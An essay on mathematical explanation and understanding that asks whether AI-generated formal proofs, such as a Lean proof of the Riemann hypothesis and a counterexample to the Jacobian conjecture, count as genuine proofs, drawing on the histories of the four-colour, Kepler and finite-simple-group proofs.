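Philosophers have mostly asked the narrower question of why one proof explains a theorem while another only establishes it. D'Alessandro, in *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof*, traces the recent discussion to Mark Steiner, who wrote in 1978 that mathematicians "routinely distinguish proofs that merely demonstrate from proofs which explain". On Steiner's account, an explanatory proof identifies a property that the result visibly depends on, and changing that property gives a related theorem. The colouring argument fits this account well, because it depends on a domino covering one square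 of each colour, and replacing the domino with a three-square piece gives the theorem about the missing corner.

D'Alessandro disputes the common assumption that explanations in mathematics always involve explanatory proofs. His example is Galois theory, which explains why some polynomial equations can be solved by a formula with roots, like the quadratic formula, and others cannot. He argues that this explanation does not depend on any particular proof. If he is right, an explanation of the Riemann hypothesis might come from a new theory of the zeta function and depend little on the 17 million lines of Lean. *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, by Lange, treats explanatory power and beauty as separate virtues, so an ugly proof may still explain its theorem.

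Steiner holds that whether a proof explains depends on the proof itself. D'Alessandro and Lehet argue in *A Noetic Account of Explanation in Mathematics* that it depends on the effect on a reader, and that a piece of mathematics explains if it produces the right kind of understanding by meeting a specific explanatory aim. If Steiner is right, Alpöge's files could already contain an explanation of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody has found, whereas D'Alessandro and Lehet's account implies that the files explain nothing until somebody understands something through them.

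The chapter *Mathematical understanding* begins with a modest definition of understanding as whatever we value in definitions, proofs and theories beyond knowing that certain statements are true. Jeremy Avigad, a logician and philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, identifies understanding with abilities. A person who understands the colouring argument can, for example, apply it to new boards and spot a misuse of it. This account is the most favourable to AI, because we can test abilities from the outside. If Claude could adapt its proof of the Riemann hypothesis to a new family of functions and say which steps needed to change, it would seem to understand the proof to that extent, whether or not any person did. Thurston would still find something missing, because he says explicitly that he means understanding by people.

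Hamami and Morris (2024), in *Understanding in mathematics*, define understanding a proof as rationally reconstructing its plan. They borrow the notion of a plan from Michael Bratman's philosophy of action, where an agent has an overall aim and fills in smaller aims that serve it. A reader reconstructs the plan by working out what each part of the proof is for. The account is good at diagnosing failures of understanding. A reader who can verify a lemma but cannot say why it is there has not reconstructed that part of the plan, and knows what to ask about.

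The plan of the search proof, though, is to try every arrangement. Anybody can grasp that at once, so on this account a reader can, oddly, understand the proof very well and still not know why the dominoes don't fit. Hamami and Morris can accept this because their account covers only one form of mathematical understanding. But reconstructing the plan of Alpöge's proof might then disappoint people. If the plan turned out to be a clever reduction to an enormous number of cases, mathematicians would understand the proof and still not know why the theorem is true.

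Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, compares several of these accounts in a June 2026 essay for Boston Review, and jokes that no two of the philosophers understand understanding in the same way. He adds that the choice between them may decide whether one thinks AI systems understand mathematics as people do, understand it in a new way, or don't need to understand it at all. The disagreement matters less to Kim, because no account of understanding gives him an explanation of the Hodge theorem that he can use.

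### Do mathematicians agree about which proofs explain?

"Explanatory" would be a poor standard for judging AI proofs if it meant only that a particular mathematician liked the proof. *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021) tested this possibility with 38 mathematicians and several proofs of a single proposition. The proofs, which are in the paper's appendix, include a one-line proof, a visual proof, a proof by contradiction and a proof with Taylor series.

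Mejía Ramos and colleagues used comparative judgement, in which each mathematician looked at two proofs at a time and picked the one with more explanatory value. This avoids asking for marks out of ten, which different people would use differently. A statistical model then combined everyone's choices into a score for each proof. The researchers describe the agreement among the mathematicians as extremely high.

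This is good evidence that mathematicians share a standard, at least for the kind of proof in the study. It is weaker evidence that anyone can measure understanding. The scores are relative, so the top proof is only the most explanatory of the set. Raters with similar training may also agree because of that training, and Thurston's topologists and analysts might well have ranked the parts of his proof differently. Most importantly, the raters judged the proofs, but nobody tested what they could do after reading them. A more direct test would be to give one group the colouring argument and another the search, then ask both about the three-square pieces.

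Neither method would work on the Riemann hypothesis yet, because both need people who have read the proof. A proof can also fail to explain for reasons other than length, as mathematicians found in July with a much shorter result.

### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that take in several complex numbers and return equally many, using only polynomials. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space near a given point. If the determinant is not zero there, the map is reversible near that point. Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured in 1939 that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map has an inverse that also uses only polynomials.

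On 19 July Alpöge announced that this is false for three variables. He had found a counterexample with Claude Fable 5, and it fits on three lines:

```
first output:   (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
second output:  y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
third output:   2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

Only two things need checking: that the determinant is constant, and that two different inputs give the same output. Routine calculus shows that everything in the determinant cancels except the number −2. The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0), so there is no inverse. Anybody can check these outputs by hand. For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), for example, the third output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

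Lean had accepted the counterexample by the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified it with Isabelle, another proof checker, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), dated the same day. People hardly needed the proof checkers, because the whole check is surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it in one sitting. But Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, whom Alpöge credits with suggesting the problem, told Fortune that although one can check the result, "it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

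In his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, explained what was missing. The calculation confirms that the determinant's nonconstant terms cancel, but it doesn't explain why. For polynomials of this degree, there could be over a thousand such terms, all of which must vanish, while a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. The example therefore "appears like a massive miracle", and a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

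A reader can ask how anyone could have found the example and why it exists. Van den Essen (2026) addresses the first question in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. He had worked on the conjecture since 1985 and could not tell how Alpöge had arrived at his map. He starts from the fact that if a map has a polynomial inverse, none of its outputs can factor. So he looks for an output that does factor, picks x + x²y + x³z, and makes the simplest choice he can at each later step. This leaves a few equations, and solving them gives Alpöge's map with the variables rescaled.

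Van den Essen's derivation uses only elementary algebra, but knowing the answer helped him, since he had noticed that the third output of Alpöge's map factors. The derivation also doesn't fully explain why the unwanted terms in the determinant vanish, because he makes a few of them vanish and then verifies that the rest do too.

Tao's post is about why the example exists. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, but the cubic doesn't always determine the two factors. If the cubic is (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), the linear factor could be any of the three brackets, with the other two forming the quadratic, so the multiplication map has no overall inverse. But suppose we know that the linear factor was t − 1, and the cubic then changes very slightly. Its roots move slightly too, and we can still tell which of them came from 1. So we can reverse the map locally, as long as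 the linear factor's root stays apart from the other two. The conjecture said that a map could not be reversible locally in this way and still lack an overall inverse.

The difficult part is getting from there to a map on ordinary three-dimensional space. The two factors have five coefficients between them and the cubic has four, so Tao imposes conditions that reduce both to three dimensions and keep the roots apart. The permitted inputs then form a curved shape inside a five-dimensional space. For the right choice of conditions, this shape is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao proves this by a calculation with coordinates, but even after writing out every step, he felt that he did not know why this one worked: "I do not have a completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this miracle".

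In August, *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) gave an explanation that does not depend on coordinates. The paper proves a general criterion for when shapes of this kind are equivalent to ordinary space, and Alpöge's example satisfies it. It also records that the geometric idea behind these explanations came from Andy Jiang one day after the announcement. Jiang had also used AI to find the idea, so AI contributed to the understanding here as well as the answer.

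Once mathematicians understood why the counterexample worked, they could go further, as with the chessboard. Alpöge's map sends three inputs to each typical output. A day later A. Gallagher had a method for constructing counterexamples that send any larger number of inputs to each typical output. David Speyer then described the examples in terms of tangent lines. Two tangents to a parabola pass through each point outside it, and the curve behind Alpöge's map has three tangents through a typical point. Near the curve two of these tangents merge, which would normally make the determinant zero. A change of variables cancels the zero by sending the merging inputs off to infinity, which the conjecture's hypothesis allows. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) extends Speyer's picture and constructs new examples in four and five dimensions that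 do not come from adding spare variables to the old ones. Gao notes that none of these counterexamples applies to the two-variable conjecture, which remains open.

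## Did mathematicians accept proofs that nobody could survey before AI?

Mathematicians found out within weeks why the Jacobian counterexample exists, partly because it fits on three lines. Since 1976 they have also accepted several much longer proofs that no one person can go through, though this usually took decades. They have rejected another proof whose author says he fully understands it.

### The four-colour theorem

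In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the English counties and noticed that four colours were enough for no two neighbouring counties to share one. He asked whether four are enough for every map. (Regions that meet only at a point don't count as neighbours.) Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and 11 years passed before Percy Heawood pointed out the mistake in it.

Later proofs all use Kempe's method. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take the smallest one. Euler's formula implies that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Leave that country blank. The other countries form a smaller map, so four colours are enough for them. If the blank country has three neighbours, a colour is left for it, so the map didn't need five colours.

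Now suppose the blank country has four neighbours, coloured red, green, blue and yellow in that order around it. We start at the red neighbour and collect every country we can reach by passing only through red and blue ones. If this chain misses the blue neighbour, we swap red and blue along it. The red neighbour turns blue, and we can colour the blank country red. If the chain reaches the blue neighbour, it cuts the green neighbour off from the yellow one, so we can swap green and yellow along the green neighbour's chain, which frees green for the blank country. For a country with five neighbours, Kempe needed two swaps in a row, and the first can break the chain that the second relies on.

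Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken got round this in 1976 by looking at larger clusters of countries, called configurations. A configuration is reducible if the smallest counterexample cannot contain it. A list of configurations is unavoidable if every candidate for the smallest counterexample contains at least one of them. An unavoidable list of reducible configurations proves the theorem, because the smallest counterexample would have to contain a configuration that it cannot contain.

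To show that a list is unavoidable, the proof gives each country a score of 6 minus its number of neighbours. In the maps the proof has to consider, these scores add up to 12. The proof then moves parts of the scores between countries by fixed rules. This leaves the total unchanged, so some country must still have a positive score. The proof goes through every arrangement that could surround such a country and finds a configuration from the list each time.

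*Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids* (2020), which reproduces part of Appel and Haken's argument, puts their list at about 2,000 configurations at first and 1,476 later. Checking that a configuration is reducible means considering the ways of colouring the ring of countries around it. Gonthier, in *Formal Proof*, counts about 20 million cases for a ring of 14 countries.

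Many mathematicians disliked the result, and philosophers asked whether it was a proof at all. *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (Thomas, 1998) quotes Appel and Haken's description of what a reader faced: 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, 400 pages of microfiche, and facts that had taken a computer about 1,200 hours to verify. They admitted that "few mathematicians have read them in any detail." The most thorough check that Thomas knew of was a master's thesis, whose author got through about 40 per cent of one of the two parts in a year. So the computer was not the only problem, since nobody had independently checked all of the part that people could check.

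Robin Thomas, Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders and Paul Seymour tried to verify Appel and Haken's proof, soon gave up, and wrote their own. Their proof follows the same plan, with 633 configurations and with 32 rules for passing scores instead of 487. It still needs a computer, but other people have verified all of it, including the programs.

Running a program many times does not reveal a mistake the programmer made when writing it, and Georges Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, saw this as a remaining weakness. In 2000 he set out to prove part of the newer proof's code correct, but then had to ask whether he had correctly specified what the code should do. The only way to be sure was to formalise the whole theorem, which he finished doing in 2005 in the proof checker Coq. He wrote a procedure that tests whether a configuration is reducible, proved once that its positive answers are always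 right, and ran it on each configuration. After that, doubts about correctness largely ended. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Buzzard says of the computer's role, "People were very upset about that. But now it's just accepted".

### Did anyone find out why four colours are enough?

Thurston was only partly right to think that the quarrel had little to do with doubts about the proof and mostly reflected a wish to understand it. Thomas and his colleagues did doubt that anyone had checked the proof, and they needed a new one to settle the matter. But mathematicians remained interested in new proofs after 2005, which they would not have done if doubt had been the whole problem.

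*The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026), the newest proof, proves more than the theorem. Earlier proofs showed that a map contains at least one reducible configuration (or a short ring of countries that serves the same purpose). This one shows that the number of these grows in proportion to the size of the map, and that they occur even in "flat" regions, where the scores have evened out to zero. A program can therefore simplify a map in many places at once, so it can colour large maps much faster. Flat regions also exist on other surfaces, such as a doughnut, so the method may work there too.

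This proof uses a list of more than 8,200 configurations, and no person needs to look at any of them. A program sorts the more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible surroundings into groups it can handle. The checks take a couple of hours on 256 processor cores. Inoue and colleagues still wrote the proof so that people could read and understand everything except the running of the programs. They use a computer where its code is easier to understand than the same analysis by hand.

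The length of the list is therefore a poor measure of how well people understand the theorem. It fell from 1,476 configurations to 633 and then rose again. *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (Steinberger, 2009) needed 2,822 because it allowed only the simplest kind of reducible configuration, in which colour swaps like Kempe's are always enough. The longer lists came with better information about where such configurations occur.

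Mathematicians still lack the explanation of the four-color theorem that they wanted in 1976. They know why an unavoidable list of reducible configurations proves the theorem, but their best explanation for why such a list exists is still that a computer helped to find one. All the known correct proofs use computers, and Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) names the theorem as a famous case in which dissatisfaction continued after the proof. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Has Haunted Mathematicians for Decades* (2026) reports that some experts think an undiscovered short proof exists.

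The four-colour theorem was still useful. Thomas describes how Louis Kauffman applied it to the vector cross product, a way of multiplying arrows in space in which the position of the brackets can change the result. Let i, j and k be arrows of length one at right angles to each other. Then (i × j) × k is zero, because i × j is k and any arrow times itself is zero. But (i × j) × i and i × (j × i) both equal j. Kauffman proved that for a product of any length and any two ways of placing the brackets, each factor can be chosen from i, j and k so that the two results are equal and not zero. His proof turns the brackets into a map and applies the four-colour theorem to it, which doesn't require knowing why the theorem holds. Kauffman also showed that his result implies the four-colour theorem, so proving his result in some other way would give a new proof of the theorem.

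### The Kepler conjecture

The usual pile of oranges at a greengrocer's fills about 74 per cent of the space, or exactly π/√18. In 1611 Johannes Kepler stated that no arrangement of equal-sized balls fills more. Thomas Hales proved this with Samuel Ferguson in 1998.

László Fejes Tóth had worked out a strategy in the 1950s for replacing the infinite pile with a problem about a few balls around a central one. In a later version of Hales's proof, the balls have radius 1, and a ball that touches the central one counts as 1. The count falls steadily to 0 as the distance between the centres grows from 2 to 2.52. The main inequality is that the counts never add up to more than 12, which implies the older result that at most 12 balls can touch another of the same size. Any arrangement that broke the inequality would give a network with certain properties. A computer lists all such networks and shows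 that none comes from a real arrangement.

Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture was hard to check because it involved so much calculation. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) reports that Hales's own code ran to well over 50,000 lines and Ferguson's separate code to 137,000, while the second four-colour proof needed fewer than 3,000. The referees ran a seminar on the proof for three years. Every specific claim they tested was essentially correct, and they ended with "a strong degree of conviction" that the approach was sound. But they could not check every step reliably, and they had still not completely certified the proof when it was published in full in 2006.

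Hales wanted more than a strong degree of conviction. In 2003 he had already announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof, which a large international team completed in 2014. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) report in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* that the hardest part of the check takes about 5,000 hours of processor time. The team corrected hundreds of small errors, the most serious of which was in the main estimate, the most technical part of the original text. In 2009 Hales's team had needed a 13-page argument to finish an incomplete step connected with that estimate. So the referees were right to believe the theorem and to withhold their full approval.

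Flyspeck certified a different proof from the one the referees had read. Hales rewrote the argument for the project, using a different way of dividing up space, and he and his colleagues say they cannot vouch for the original text or its code. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes paper and its Lean code differ in a similar way, but Hales's team listed the main differences between their two proofs themselves.

The proof was more useful to later mathematics than its reputation suggests. Geometers also used its main inequality to settle two other open problems, Bezdek's strong dodecahedral conjecture and Fejes Tóth's contact conjecture. They could do this because they understood what the inequality meant, even though they relied on a computer to prove it.

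### A proof spread over 15,000 pages

Human proofs can also be too long for one person to survey, as with the classification of the finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations of a cube. The finite simple groups are the finite groups that cannot be broken down into smaller groups, much as primes cannot be factored. The classification theorem states that each of them belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of the 26 sporadic groups.

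This proof, too, starts from a smallest counterexample. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson took 255 pages to prove that this counterexample would have an even number of elements. It must then contain a symmetry that undoes itself when repeated, and group theorists used the elements that commute with this symmetry to work out what the whole group could be. There were a huge number of possibilities, and *Theoretical mathematics*, the 1993 paper by Jaffe and Quinn that prompted Thurston's essay, estimates that the classification fills 15,000 journal pages. Daniel Gorenstein planned the work and divided it among an informal team.

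Mathematicians accepted the result because specialists vouched for each piece. Buzzard told Live Science that this is quite normal, and that some papers have 20 authors who each understand one part, while nobody understands the whole. E. B. Davies was more worried. According to a reader's comment on *Two articles on formal computer proof* (2005), Davies counted the classification among three crises in twentieth-century mathematics, along with the four-colour proof and Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

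Davies had a point, because people began to rely on the proof before it was complete. Gorenstein announced in the early 1980s that the work was finished, but the part about "quasithin" groups existed only as an unfinished manuscript. Even Jaffe and Quinn, in a 1993 paper about the harm done by unproved claims, listed the classification as an achievement. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004, in two volumes totaling about 1,200 pages, and the list of groups did not change.

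Mathematicians have used the classification as a black box more than almost any other theorem. For example, to prove that every finite simple group can be built from two of its elements, they go down the list and check each family. Nobody knows a proof that avoids the list. Someone who uses the classification this way needs to know which groups are on the list, but not why there are no others.

The mathematicians who understand the proof of the classification of finite simple groups are getting old, and many have retired or died. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began a reorganised proof that newcomers could learn from. Gorenstein died in 1992, before the first volume came out, and the series was still incomplete at ten volumes in 2023. Papers may not be enough to replace the specialists. In Thurston's experience, mathematical knowledge was in the minds of the people working on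 a topic, and the written documents "were not really primary." He could ask colleagues whether a published result was sound, and they sometimes knew that it was false. Formal proofs can help establish which results are sound. The odd-order theorem of Feit and Thompson has had one since 2012, and in 2026 Axiom announced one for the whole classification. If Axiom's definitions are right, the classification will stay certain after the specialists have gone, but students will have nobody to ask how the argument works.

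### When only the author understands

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a number theorist in Kyoto, announced a proof of the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns two whole numbers a and b with no common factor, their sum c, and the product of the different primes that divide any of the three. For 5 + 16 = 21 these primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and their product is 210, which is much larger than 21. The sum 1 + 8 = 9 is unusual because the primes are 2 and 3, and their product, 6, is smaller than 9. The conjecture is that c rarely exceeds the product by much. More precisely, for any fixed power greater than 1, c exceeds the product raised to that power only finitely many times.

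Mochizuki's argument took about 500 pages and relied on a theory of his own that other number theorists could not follow. That November, O'Neil (2012) argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that his argument was not yet a proof. She held that a proof has to convince other mathematicians and that the author is responsible for convincing them.

Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto in 2018 arguing with Mochizuki, according to 鹭羽 (2026), in *Claude一口气连破8大世纪猜想，横扫数论界*. They then wrote *Why abc is still a conjecture*, a report identifying what they regarded as a fatal gap in a central step. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his theory. A journal of his own institute published his papers in 2021, but most number theorists still treated the conjecture as open.

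The dispute was still unresolved in December 2026, though a different proof of abc may soon appear. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reports that on 7 December Alpöge announced proofs of abc and several other famous results, which he and a colleague had found with Claude. He had released only the statements in Lean, with `sorry` in place of every proof. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, expected the proofs to follow shortly. If they do and Lean accepts them, abc will be a theorem, but that won't settle whether Mochizuki's argument works.

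Jaffe and Quinn had worried about a milder version of this problem, in which the author is probably right but does not publish the details. They argued that this could harm a field because mathematicians rarely get credit for proving a result that somebody else has already claimed. If a famous mathematician announces a theorem and leaves out most of the proof, filling it in is a lot of work for little reward, so others work on something else and the area dies. Jaffe and Quinn thought this had happened to topology after Henri Poincaré's intuitive paper of 1895, whose ideas were not really developed for another 15 or 20 years. They also cited Thurston's geometrization theorem, about the possible shapes of a large class of three-dimensional spaces, and complained that for many people his claim "became a roadblock rather than an inspiration." They proposed that authors label such work as speculative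 and leave a major share of the credit to whoever proves it.

Thurston remembered it differently. He sent notes on his ideas to about 1,200 people, who ran seminars on them and wrote back asking for more details. Topologists soon accepted his theorem and began to quote it. He was deliberately slow to publish all the proofs he knew, so that others could find some for themselves, and the subject flourished. Mathematicians instead left foliations, a field where he had promptly published his most important proofs. His recollection is not neutral, but the comparison counts against Jaffe and Quinn's example. Later events also count against it, because in 2002 and 2003 Grigori Perelman proved a more general conjecture of Thurston's by a different method, as Thurston had thought likely.

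Thurston's missing details probably did less harm than Jaffe and Quinn feared because topologists who got stuck could ask him what he meant. They came away able to use his ideas. Scholze and Stix also questioned Mochizuki in person, but they left convinced that his proof failed.

### What is different about the Riemann hypothesis

Appel, Haken and Hales could each explain to a colleague in a few minutes how their proof was supposed to work. They had chosen the strategy and left the cases to a computer, as people usually do in proofs by massive search. Gorenstein took much the same approach to the classification of finite simple groups, but he left the cases to other mathematicians.

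Doubters who knew a proof's strategy could redo the proof themselves. Thomas and his colleagues could not get through Appel and Haken's proof, but they knew its strategy, so they carried it out again with their own configurations and programs. Thomas then invited sceptical readers to write their own programs. Hales could rewrite his proof for Flyspeck because he knew which parts he could change without breaking the rest.

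Nobody could do this with the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. Alpöge's files contained every step, but readers had no outline showing which steps were central to the argument. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician who posts under that name, called the AI's output "inscrutable" that day and planned to read a human proof attempt of about a thousand pages instead. Mathematicians had to work out the proof's strategy from its 17 million lines before they could learn from it or write a second proof using the same approach.

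Mathematicians could at least be sure that there was a correct proof to study. The four-colour theorem was formally proved 29 years after its original proof, and the Kepler conjecture about 16 years after. In both cases people could explain the plan long before they were certain of the details. With the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians were certain of the proof after a day but still couldn't explain its plan. Not every AI proof need be so hard to explain. Alpöge says the main thing he and his colleague had to find for the December results was "the right definition", and other mathematicians can learn a definition and try it on their own problems.

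## Is an argument that no one understands a proof, and does it give knowledge?

The day after Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib declared their "full confidence" in it. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede then published an article whose title put the word "proof" in quotation marks. Their main complaint is about what a proof is, so it would stand even if the computer check were perfect. People who argue about this often confuse three questions: whether anyone knows that the hypothesis is true, whether the Lean files count as a proof, and whether anyone has solved the problem.

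### Answers and solutions

The two philosophers had already made their case in September, after OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations. In *After Math* (2026), De Toffoli and Duede recall the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that answers the question of life, the universe and everything with the number 42. They grant that OpenAI supplied much more than this, but think that it still left out something mathematicians wanted. Their argument comes down to five premises:

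1. The word "proof" covers two notions. A logical proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check without understanding the argument. An intelligible proof conveys ideas that mathematicians can grasp, pass on to other experts, connect with what they already know and use to make progress.
2. A genuine proof is both logical and intelligible.
3. The two used to come together, because nobody could write down an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas behind it. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one.
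4. Solving a mathematical problem takes a genuine proof.
5. AI has supplied logical proofs of some famous results, but it is not clear that it has supplied intelligible ones.

If all five are true, mathematicians have an answer to each of these problems, even a certified one, and may still lack a solution.

Few people would dispute premises 1 and 3. Premise 5 describes the present and could stop being true at any time. It fits the Riemann hypothesis, for which Alpöge released no paper, better than Navier-Stokes, for which OpenAI had published a written argument. But *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that three days later Alpöge called his figure of 250,000 pages a joke. The real length was about 60,000 pages. He had padded it on purpose and guessed that most of it was unnecessary, so an intelligible proof may be closer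 than his announcement suggested.

The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 2, that a genuine proof must be intelligible, and premise 4, that only a genuine proof solves a problem. De Toffoli and Duede defend premise 2 by comparing a valid proof that nobody can follow with an inspiring argument that has gaps in its logic. They consider the second at least as serious a problem, so they are not holding machines to a special standard. For premise 4 they appeal to the Clay Mathematics Institute, which explains on its Navier-Stokes page why it wants a proof: "Because a proof gives not only certitude, but also understanding."

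### Hilbert's definition

The opposing view is that a proof is whatever meets the formal definition. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, attributes this definition to David Hilbert, who gave it about a hundred years ago. Under it, a proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, A and "if A then B". The definition does not require a reader, so a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis would count, and so would a complete search through the ways of placing dominoes on a chessboard.

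Nesterov, a PhD student at Stanford, compares Hilbert's definition of a proof with the definition of a computable function that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing gave at about the same time. Roughly, a function is computable if some idealised computer can work it out. People have largely accepted that a program need not be intelligible. A neural network trained to tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs is still a program, even though nobody can look at the numbers inside it and say how it tells them apart. A defender of Hilbert's definition can ask why proofs should be any different.

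Nesterov disagrees. He thinks the formal definition let mathematicians boast that only their subject had completely objective truth, and he calls the boast "a convenient lie" because, as far as he knows, no mathematician has ever submitted an article written strictly in Hilbert's system. According to Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Can AI truly prove anything?»*, the essay concludes that some results are "simply correct", which means people can verify but not comprehend them, while others are "mathematically proved", which means people understand them. On this view, an AI that produces formal proofs is not yet doing mathematics. Nesterov also warns that putting AI's efficiency ahead of human understanding could permanently destroy mathematical thinking.

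Nesterov is right about what mathematicians submit. Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell needed 379 pages to reach a formal proof that 1 + 1 = 2. But defenders of the formal definition can accept this, because they don't have to say that mathematicians write formal proofs. *What Is Mathematical Rigor?* (Burgess and De Toffoli, 2022) uses the name "standard view" for the claim that an argument is a rigorous proof if and only if one could in principle convert it into a formal one. The paper treats this as a family of views that differ on what the conversion involves. It may only fill in missing steps, or it may have to replace a diagram with something quite different. It may start from the axioms or from results that everyone already accepts, and it may be routine or require invention.

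On every version, though, a written proof is rigorous because somebody could produce a formal proof to match it. It would be strange, then, to deny that a formal proof somebody has actually produced is a proof. Burgess and De Toffoli remark that exhibiting a formal proof may not be the best way to convince mathematicians that one exists. That was sensible in 2022, when they presumably had human readers in mind. In November 2026 Alpöge exhibited a formal proof and, because nobody had to read it, convinced people within a day.

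Critics of the standard view look at what proofs are for. *Epistemic Value of Proof*, for example, accepts that proofs should be correct but argues that they work as proofs because of their value for mathematicians' aims. This view fits De Toffoli and Duede's premise 2 well. It also makes the status of Alpöge's files a matter of degree, since they provide certainty extremely well but serve other purposes hardly at all.

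Premise 2 also has the awkward consequence that if someone explained the argument in the Lean files next year, the files would become part of a genuine proof without having changed. It is also hard to say how much of a proof has to be intelligible. The mathematician E. R. Swart argued in 1980 that if the computer proof of the four-colour theorem does not explain the theorem, then no proof by cases explains anything. Such a proof shows that the theorem holds if every case has a certain property, lists the cases, and confirms the property for each. The argument has the same form whether we check the cases in our heads or by machine. De Toffoli and Duede could accept the four-colour proof as intelligible because people understand its plan, but they would then be asking for much less than an explanation of why the theorem is true.

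### Did computers turn mathematics into an experimental science?

Philosophers first debated this question in 1979, when Thomas Tymoczko wrote about the four-colour theorem. The older belief was that mathematical knowledge is a priori, meaning that we can have it by reasoning alone. Tymoczko thought this was the first theorem that people knew a posteriori, meaning that their knowledge of it depended on observation.

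*Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs Tymoczko's argument. Traditionally, a proof is convincing, surveyable and formalisable. The four-colour proof convinces mathematicians and can be formalised, but it is not surveyable, because nobody could go through its calculations in a lifetime. People believe the calculations because they trust the computer, and that trust rests on "a complex set of empirical factors", such as how reliable the hardware is. On this argument, running the program is a kind of experiment. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians had to change their concept of proof to allow for the kind of error that occurs in experiments.

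Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If we worry that the computer made a mistake, we doubt that the proof is correct, but that gives us no reason to think a correct one would be a proof in some new sense. Teller added that a good mathematician's complicated proof is still a proof in the ordinary sense even if Teller cannot follow it, and he thought the same of a computer's proof that no mathematician can follow.

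This works against Tymoczko, since steps do not become less valid when nobody reads them. It works less well against De Toffoli and Duede. The proof in Teller's example is intelligible to somebody, because the good mathematician understands it. A proof that nobody can follow lacks the intelligibility that De Toffoli and Duede say a genuine proof needs.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker conceded that using a computer brings something empirical into a proof but denied that this was new. Someone who multiplies 131 by 137 on paper and gets 17,947 believes the answer partly because they believe they carried the digits and read their own handwriting correctly. If such beliefs about events in the world make knowledge empirical, much of mathematics was empirical long before 1976.

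Dag Prawitz later agreed with Tymoczko that anyone who relies on a computer in this way knows the theorem only a posteriori. But he pointed out that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's. Prawitz was right to separate "empirical" from "doubtful", which are easily confused. Burgess and De Toffoli quote the Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky, who said that other mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. Because of this, mathematicians had accepted some of his own incorrect arguments for a time. By contrast, several independent programs have checked every step of the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

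Appel said that when Haken's son presented the proof of the four color theorem at Berkeley, the audience divided by age. People over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while people under forty could not believe a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations.

Stuart Shanker went further than Tymoczko. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, he held that a proof must let us grasp the rule that connects its steps, and that a description of a machine's operations cannot do this. In his view, Appel and Haken had found an empirical solution to the four-colour problem but had not proved a theorem.

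Secco and Pereira answer him with a distinction from O. Bradley Bassler. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can check each step, and globally surveyable if a person can understand why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. The four-colour proof is globally but not locally surveyable, because readers can understand the computer's instructions and why a successful run would prove the theorem. Anyone could start the same calculations by hand, though they would never finish.

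Their answer helps less with the Riemann hypothesis. A person reading one line a minute for eight hours every day would need about 97 years to read the proof's 17 million lines, so it is not locally surveyable. As for global surveyability, we can understand why a statement must follow from the axioms if the kernel accepts a proof of it, but that reason is the same for every theorem in Lean. In November nobody could give a reason specific to the zeta function.

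There is still a good case that checking a formal proof is unlike an experiment. Shelley Stillwell, another philosopher, noted that a properly repeated experiment can have a different outcome, whereas if we repeat a proof and get a different result, it was not the same proof. If one of the machines that compiled Alpöge's files had disagreed with the rest, its owner would have looked for a fault in the machine, and nobody would have suspected that the locations of the zeta function's zeros had changed.

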